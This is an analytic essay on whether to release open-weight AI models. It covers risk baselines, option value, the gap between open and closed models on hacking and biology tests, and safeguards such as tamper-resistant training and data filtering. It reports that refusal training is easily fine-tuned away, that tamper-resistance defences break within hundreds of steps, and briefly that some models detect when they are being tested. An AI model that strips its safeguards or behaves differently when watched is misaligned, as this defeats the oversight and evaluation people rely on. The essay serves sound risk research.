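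The burden of proof also affects who has to do the research. Before release, only the developer and the testers it admits can examine the model, so critics cannot produce most of the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues want from them. Developers have a commercial interest in the result. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to fund research independent of developers. A regulator could also require developers to test a model against stated baselines and leave the decision to someone else.

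Even good tests leave uncertainty about how much harm a model will cause, because they measure what it can do and not how many people will misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a deployed system's effect on later risk as complex and dependent on context. Regulators might never act if they had to wait for this uncertainty to disappear, and developers might never publish a model if they had to remove the uncertainty first.

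### When the baseline moves

Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk from what is already available. With existing tools, 10 in 1,000 attempts succeed. Five successive releases, each adding 10%, raise the number to 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 and 16.1. Each release passes, but together they raise the risk by 61%, an increase the regulator would have rejected in a single release.

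The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this build-up. It is also more cautious about the test than the 2025 edition was, presenting marginal risk as one approach that is hard to put into practice.

One remedy is to specify the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies use the two inconsistently. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

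With a fixed baseline of 10 successes and a limit of 25%, the first two releases in the example would pass and the third would fail. The third developer could object that its model adds no more than the others did, and that its rivals have used up the allowance. Blocking it would also reduce successes only modestly, from 13.3 to 12.1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves the choice of baseline open in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It says a fixed baseline is consistent but may disadvantage a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving baseline allows "risk creep".

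A moving baseline can also affect closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to relax their own safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and promised to remain more protective than the rival.

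Strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use a less protected one instead. As Williams and colleagues point out, this assumes that attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Switching from a closed model to an open one can be difficult because it may require expensive hardware. So if an open release led closed developers to relax their safeguards, it would help attackers who would never have run the open model. An assessment of the open model alone would miss that effect.

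Williams and colleagues also compare the problem to the case of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every operator liable, because otherwise no one would be held responsible for the death. An AI developer is in a similar position when its model is one of several that could each enable the same attack.

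*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the moral objection more bluntly, arguing that one laboratory's carelessness does not excuse another that also risks starting a pandemic. The post also argues that developers can evade a limit on each increase in risk by making smaller increases, and that ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month. A limit on the total increase per year would address both problems, though the regulator would have to divide the allowance among developers.

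A commenter challenged the post's claim that each of three to ten developers would account for a third to a tenth of the total risk. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first one built has a 10% chance of being safe. The risk of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted that the original estimate was too simple but said it is more accurate when the risks are small. The example also supports the main objection, since the third developer's contribution looks minor in a situation that nobody should accept.

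There is still a good argument for the moving baseline. If attackers already have equivalent help, restricting one more model burdens its legitimate users and protects almost nobody. Kapoor and colleagues also allowed for reference points other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst can follow their six steps with a fixed baseline.

The baseline for measuring marginal risk should depend on what the decision-maker controls. A developer that controls only its own release needs to know how much risk that release would add to the world as it is. A government that can set rules for every developer should also consider the combined effect of a series of releases, compared with a world in which it had stopped the series earlier. It can make this comparison only for future models, because the help that published weights provide is already permanent.

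Concordia AI and Z.ai try to combine the two in their framework. They accept the comparison with existing tools and closed models but tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. However, the framework's levels of scrutiny could undermine this effort. A model that exceeds the best closed ones gets the most intensive checks, while one well below them needs only light measures. As closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous ability would qualify for lighter checks, even if society had become no better at defending itself.

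### What the test leaves to judgement

The comparison is most useful for finding where people disagree. Two analysts may both accept that an open model gives accurate advice on a harmful task, but reach opposite conclusions because one compares it with a search engine and the other assumes that new defences will arrive in time. Once they write down their baselines and assumptions, they can often test them. They can also show that a model only repeats help that people can easily get elsewhere, or that another point in the chain is a better place to intervene.

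Measuring the added risk does not determine how much of it to accept. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps do not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of withholding a model. Anyone who includes the benefits should measure them from the same baseline as the risks, because a closed model that already provides most of the help an attacker would want may also provide much of what legitimate users want. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the size of the economic benefits was also largely undocumented.

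The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of publishing a model may outweigh the added risk when the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, but that this depends on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Two governments could therefore agree on every figure in the invented example and still disagree about whether three extra successes in 1,000 attempts were too many. The test also leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of yet, because the analyst begins by naming a threat, and better measurement cannot fix this.

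## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

A developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but an open release cannot be undone. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of keeping that choice. Economists worked out how to calculate this value in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on wild land.

### Option value

The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Suppose a landowner can build now, which is permanent, or leave the land alone and decide later. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth in its natural state, but this will become clearer with time. An owner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will build too readily, because that comparison ignores the option to wait and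 pick whichever turns out better.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates this as a formula. If B is the later benefit of building, P is the later benefit of preserving, and E stands for an average over everything that might happen, the option value is

E[max(B, P)] − max(E[B], E[P]).

The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the result for someone who has to choose on averages alone. The first is never smaller than the second, so the option value is never negative, even for someone who does not mind risk. Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something from it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours delay in more situations than economists had recognised, though not in all.

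Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep the option of releasing a model later. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a firm that decides in each period whether to open its AI model permanently or keep it closed, in which case it earns fees from its interface and can decide again later. Those fees depend partly on how good the open alternatives are, so a strong open rival can push the firm towards publication even if the firm has learned nothing new about the dangers.

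### The sums for a release

Suppose publishing a model brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability p, the model is dangerous and publishing it also causes a one-time loss of 200. The developer can publish now, or wait one period, find out for certain whether the model is dangerous, and publish only if it is safe.

| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Average result |
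|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | 20 | −180 | 20 − 200p |
| Wait, then publish if safe | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10p |
| Wait, with an even chance that a rival publishes | 10 | −100 | 10 − 110p |

Plain cost-benefit reasoning compares publishing now with never publishing. Publishing is better if 20 − 200p is greater than 0, that is, if p is below 10%.

If the developer can wait, publishing now must also be worth more than waiting. That requires 20 − 200p to be greater than 10 − 10p, which lowers the limit on p to about 5.3%. At a risk of 8%, for example, publishing now is worth 4 on average, so a calculation that ignored the option to wait would approve it, but waiting is worth 9.2. By waiting, the developer gives up a benefit of 10 in the first period and avoids an 8% chance of a much larger loss.

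The last row adds a rival with a 50% chance of publishing an equally dangerous model during the wait. The calculation includes the harm from the rival's model but not its benefit, and assumes that a second dangerous release would add no further harm. Publishing now is better if 20 − 200p > 10 − 110p, or 10 > 90p, so the limit on p rises to about 11%.

This limit is higher than the original 10% because the rival may cause the harm even if the developer waits. At a risk of 10.5%, publishing does more harm than good on average (−1), but waiting is slightly worse (−1.55). The option to wait still has value and keeps the limit lower than it would otherwise be. With the same rival, the limit would be 20% if the developer had to publish now or never.

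The limits depend heavily on the assumptions. If the rival's chance of publishing is 75%, the limit is 25%, and if it is 90%, there is no limit. With no rival and a possible loss of 2,000 instead of 200, the limit falls to 0.5%. A developer that is unsure whether the worst case is a costly fraud or an epidemic therefore cannot get a reliable answer from the formula.

### "Someone else will publish it"

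In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think researchers should decide whether to publish without considering that a rival is likely to publish. They think each researcher should ask what the whole field should do.

Suppose two developers have similar models with an 8% risk, and each believes there is an even chance that the other will publish. Each has an expected value of 4 from publishing and 1.2 from waiting, so both publish. If they could rely on each other to wait, each would have an expected value of 9.2. A binding agreement or a law could make that possible, and would bring the limit back to 5.3%. But if a developer cannot influence a foreign rival, ignoring that rival does not prevent the harm it causes, so the rule suits governments and industry bodies better than a company acting alone.

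Even a well-meaning rival may release a model that should have been withheld. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group of well-meaning people will act too often if any one of them can act for all. The most optimistic member decides, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits.

Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, and each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing is beneficial. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is more than 80%. The problem is worse when nobody can undo the release. Real developers rely on some of the same tests and so make some of the same mistakes, which lowers these figures. Commercial motives,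 which the model leaves out, may raise them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence, or demand a larger margin of benefit before acting because the most optimistic estimate tends to be wrong. They could also defer to a group decision, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference had agreed on safety guidelines. They could hold a majority vote, but if only those able to publish a dangerous model can vote, the vote excludes anyone who thought it unwise to build one. National laws help only within a country, since the most permissive country can still allow the release.

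Giving every party a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one would then decide. Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone.

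Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that some rashness was a useful correction. A similar reluctance is hard to see in AI, where the July letter in favour of open weights drew wide support.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The example assumes a loss of 200, but the size of the loss depends on what attackers and defenders each do with the model. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during the debate over the staged release of GPT-2. Researchers who published similar models justified it with an argument borrowed from computer security, that attackers will find the method anyway and defenders need to study it.

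Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws, which are usually easy to patch, with a method a researcher published in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. They expect many AI attacks to be more like the lock problem, because AI can imitate people. For example, criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch.

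Software that detects machine-made material helps only up to a point. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that if they first removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it themselves. Published weights particularly help people who cannot afford to train a model. A state agency might manage without them, but that is little evidence that others could. Large technology companies, which often have to build the defences, may also be able to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only deliberate misuse and set aside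 the wider benefits of openness, so a release that harms security could still be worthwhile.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) extends the argument about state agencies. If well-resourced attackers can steal a model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one, while small defenders cannot, keeping it closed delays the defenders more. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so publishing the model would give new access to a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

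But opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other way to get the model, would gain nearly its full capability. If defenders instead find substitutes much faster than sophisticated attackers do, those attackers can gain 3.7 times as much from publication as the defenders.

Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Best in |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
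| Early access for selected defenders, then publication | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the assumptions chosen, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share for controlled access rose from 7.7% to 32.3%. Nobody has yet measured the quantities that matter most, such as how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes.

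Theft weakens the case for waiting, because attackers get the model while most defenders do not. In the example, a 10% chance that thieves take a dangerous model during the wait and do the full damage would raise the limit from 5.3% to 5.9%. Even 5.9% may be too high, because a thief who doesn't share the model would probably do less damage than a public release. Better security would reduce the risk of theft without releasing the model.

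Attackers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six Chinese AI companies did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Keeping a model closed may therefore delay competitors, at least well-resourced ones, for less time than its developer expects.

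### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that nobody can keep a dangerous ability scarce for long. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell at a similar rate, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

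Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first clear warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Society can use this time to protect power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines that work against many viruses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread, because limiting its spread becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI.

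Toner values the present lag between closed models and their open equivalents, and supports limited delays to extend it rather than publishing everything at once. Better forecasts of dangerous abilities would also lengthen this buffer by starting it earlier. She warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more capable. She does not expect the strategy to work against AI systems that escape human control.

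Delaying a release protects people only if they use the time to prepare. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders will have their protection in place before publication and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one barely helps. In the baseline case, where defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. It therefore makes more sense to tie publication to finished work, such as tested patches, than to a date.

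The buffer also depends on every developer, because one company's delay cannot extend it if another publishes an equivalent model. In July 2026 AISI put this lag at four to seven months for hacking tasks, which may be enough to repair some software but is far too short to develop a new vaccine.

### Which assumptions fail

Real tests are less conclusive than the example, in which one period of waiting reveals the truth. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The *Frontier Open-Weight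 AI Risk Management Framework* notes that some models can also detect when they are being tested.

Suppose a test never flags a safe model as dangerous but detects only 80% of dangerous ones. The limit for publishing immediately then rises from 5.3% to 6.6%. If the test detects only half of dangerous models, the limit returns to 10%, because the developer learns too little to make waiting worthwhile. But a weaker test can also lead a developer not to publish. At a risk of 15%, a developer with a perfect test would wait and publish if the model passed. With the test that misses half of dangerous models, a pass would still leave a risk of about 8%. The developer would then keep the model closed, because that risk is too high to justify publishing for the one remaining period of benefit.

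The example also assumes that waiting uses up half of the model's useful life. The limit would be about 1% if waiting used up a tenth, and about 9% if it used up nine tenths. Commey records actual delays ranging from 11 days for Kimi K3 to about nine months for GPT-2. A short wait uses up little of the model's useful life but may not leave enough time for serious tests, while after a long wait the model may be outdated by the time it is released.

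Waiting is also more attractive if the benefits of publication survive the delay. In the example, the second period's benefit survives, but if users had meanwhile committed to another product and that benefit fell from 10 to 5, the limit would rise to 7.7%. Researchers can still study a model's inner workings after a year's delay, but a defender who needed the model during an attack that year has lost the benefit. Developers are poor judges of this loss because, as Commey points out, a company that sells access to a closed model profits from the delay, while one that hopes to undercut a competitor may publish too soon.

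Limited access can recover part of the loss. If customers and vetted researchers already received 4 of the first period's 10 through a hosted service, without added harm, publication would bring forward only the other 6, and the limit would fall to about 3.2%. Commey also suggests giving incident responders a vetted model to run on their own machines, since a hosted model may refuse to examine malicious code. This would help defenders without making the weights public, as long as none of them leaked the file.

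The original theory also assumes what Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning", meaning that information becomes available over time whether or not anyone acts. But some information about an open model becomes available only after release, when outsiders start to modify it and criminals try to use it. The developer learns nothing by waiting if release is the only way to learn.

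In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander expects a small AI-assisted disaster to prompt governments to act before a large one happens, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack in between. Even if there is one, a government could stop only later releases, and the model used in the attack would remain in circulation. A developer can reduce that danger by releasing a less capable version first, but people may still find a serious misuse for the more capable model that they didn't find for the earlier one.

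## Tests of open models' capabilities and safeguards

The time gained from a delay depends partly on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Testers can measure this speed and check whether a safeguard still works once outsiders can retrain the model. They have done most of this work on hacking and much less on biology.

### The gap in hacking ability

Researchers usually express the capability gap between open and closed models in months, by counting the time between the release of an open model and that of a leading closed model that performs about as well. The UK's AI Security Institute published such a comparison in July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which it considered candidates for the best open model at hacking.

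Both models attempted 70 short tasks that each required a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out how a finished program works. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 a professional with one to three years' experience, 19 a professional with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

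At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and its final result was about the same as that of Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking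 even at release.

AISI concluded from these results that open models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The figures of 4 and 7 come from different tests, so the range is not a margin of error. The range also fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which must have been more than seven months behind on the simulated attack. AISI gives that test less weight because it has few such simulations, and because a model may get stuck either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't follow a long plan.

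The open models were much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices.

| Test | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length attempt at the simulated attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

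AISI did not run the open models on their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed. It also made no special effort to get the models' best performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities as a result. The study covered only hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. AISI could not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

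### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot made the model available and before it published the weights. They tested the model on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. ExploitBench measures how far the model gets, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker chooses.

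| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | About 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the US average on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, scored 24% and reached step 11 on average, so Kimi K3 was a clear advance but remained well behind the closed models.

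Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3 first completed it only three months later, but that gap may understate how far it trailed the leading models. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 45%. Its failure to run code of its choice in any of 41 cases is firmer evidence that it lacked an ability the leading models had.

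The testers switched off the safeguards that normally surround the closed models to find out the most that each model could do, so a member of the public would not get the same help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

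### Why estimates of the gap differ

CAISI had found a larger gap in May. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. To combine the results, CAISI used a method that educational researchers developed for exams. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

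p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts the abilities into points, and each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would solve more than 90% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On GPQA, a well-known public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%.

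AISI found a similar pattern in data from 2025. Open models were about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of mainstream benchmarks. They were up to eight months behind on tests by the non-profit METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. AISI suggests the gap may be wider on METR's tests because developers outside the lead tune their models more heavily for mainstream benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

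More recent estimates of the gap are lower. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated a gap of 4.4 months from METR data in September 2026. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind a closed US model on one index. Kimi still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

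Observers also disagree about whether open models are falling further behind closed ones. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's May results as showing a widening gap, whereas AISI found in July that the gap in hacking had narrowed. The two institutes tested different abilities, and GLM-5.2 came out between their reports. The trend also depends on whether the gap is measured in months or points, because an open model that stays eight months behind will fall further behind in points if closed models start to improve faster.

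The ranking of two open models can depend on the test. In CAISI's late 2025 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on one set of hacking tasks (50.5% to 42.2%) but lower on another (40.0% to 49.5%).

All these comparisons use the best open models, which many people cannot run at home. Kimi K3's files are about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes uses at least 64 specialised processors. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server is 10 points behind the top of the index, and the best one for a single processor is 23 points behind. The gap is therefore longer than four months for someone without rented computing power.

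### Biology

Official tests provide less evidence about whether open models could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI's July study did not cover biology, and CAISI's science benchmarks measure general scientific ability. On one set of research problems and olympiad questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

Independent assessments have found some open models close to leading models in capability. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes a study of several open models whose capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of leading models. The Next Web reports that SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking.

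In a trial by AISI, people without scientific training were asked to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who used only the internet, with an uncertainty range of 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

AISI did not name the models in that trial, which took place before the end of 2025. If open models trail by four to eight months in biology too, they have probably reached that level since. But someone with a feasible written procedure would still have to make the virus. AISI also found that models at the time struggled to design plasmids (circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, although they could find the component sequences.

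### From test scores to harm

In December 2026 AISI reported a much harder hacking test than The Last Ones. The simulated network, Zero Energy, had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a route for attackers to find. OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time they completed a run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time as $168 and 15.4 hours. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so the results do not measure the gap between open and closed models, but they mean that an open model could complete The Last Ones every time and still be far behind closed models.

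Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets in some ways. Its computers had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off some Windows security features, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

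Laboratory tests can rank models and show what they can do under known conditions, but they cannot show how many people would misuse the models or how defenders would respond. Guerra adds that a biological attack is very hard to test from start to finish, so researchers test parts of it and have to judge how much each part matters.

A precise success rate can imply different levels of risk in different settings. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of software could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably expose someone trying to stay unnoticed.

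A low score can be more informative than a high one, because a model that fails simplified tasks is unlikely to complete real ones. But this holds only if the testers have tried hard to make the model succeed.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Removing refusal training from published weights usually takes few resources, so testing only how often the released version refuses harmful requests is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could get from it.

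Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find the worst an attacker could do with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether someone could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a "High" model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats.

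*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* considers a skilled team of attackers with good data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To play this role, OpenAI made private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and had extra training in biology or hacking. It compared them mainly with its closed model o3.

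The biology version did better than o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. The hacking version never beat o3, and extra training barely helped. Without hints, no model in the comparison completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

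OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", so the worst version of gpt-oss should also be below "High" if it was no more capable than o3. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that gpt-oss had not reached that level, and the findings contributed to the decision to publish. gpt-oss may not have been far below "High" in biology, as OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High".

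OpenAI acknowledged limits to the study. The training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some had wide margins of error. OpenAI also warned that small advances from one open release to the next could eventually produce a "High" model.

OpenAI's results covered one model at one time. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack. The two simulations differed, but by then a developer could no longer assume that open models were too weak to carry out a long attack.

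The method remains more useful than the result because it tests the model that an attacker would actually use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a March 2026 review by Stephen Casper and 21 co-authors, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Few developers have OpenAI's resources, and a less thorough test could miss abilities that a well-funded attacker would find.

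### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can try to train a model so that later fine-tuning does not easily restore harmful behaviour. In some versions of this tamper-resistant training, they simulate attempts to undo the safeguards during training and adjust the weights to withstand them.

These defences have tended to do better in their inventors' tests than in other people's. Casper and colleagues write that inventors often report that their defences resist harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tried to break the defences, the best lasted only a few hundred training steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). Most standard methods failed within dozens of steps. Some that lasted longer made the model noticeably less knowledgeable or fluent.

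Each defence also protects mainly against the kinds of attack its developers trained it to resist, and fine-tuning is not the only way to change a model. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, but they also say there may be no method that, applied late in training, can fully remove what a model has already learned.

Other researchers have tried to train models on false information about dangerous procedures, so that someone who gets past the refusals receives wrong instructions. This does not yet work reliably when questions are reworded, and it can also change the model's answers about other facts.

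### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave hazardous material out of a model's training data, which avoids the difficulty of removing the knowledge later. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology material before training gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of certain other biology data. These changes had no clear effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction, was about as good as gpt-oss at general tasks and no better at biology.

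In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success with stricter filtering. They searched the training data for suspicious keywords, then used a machine-learning classifier to identify high-risk documents. The filtering removed 8–9% of the data (University of Oxford, 2025) and took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Language models trained from scratch on the remaining data resisted more than 300 million tokens of fine-tuning aimed at restoring the missing knowledge.

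The university says the filter removed "only the relevant materials", but in the later review, O'Brien, Casper and others say it also removed many harmless documents. That matters most to developers who want their models to be good at biology.

The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave them a textbook or scientific paper containing the missing information. Making the models more resistant to fine-tuning would not fix this. Many models can now also search the web themselves. A model without background knowledge may be worse at finding and interpreting the right sources, as a human novice would be, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

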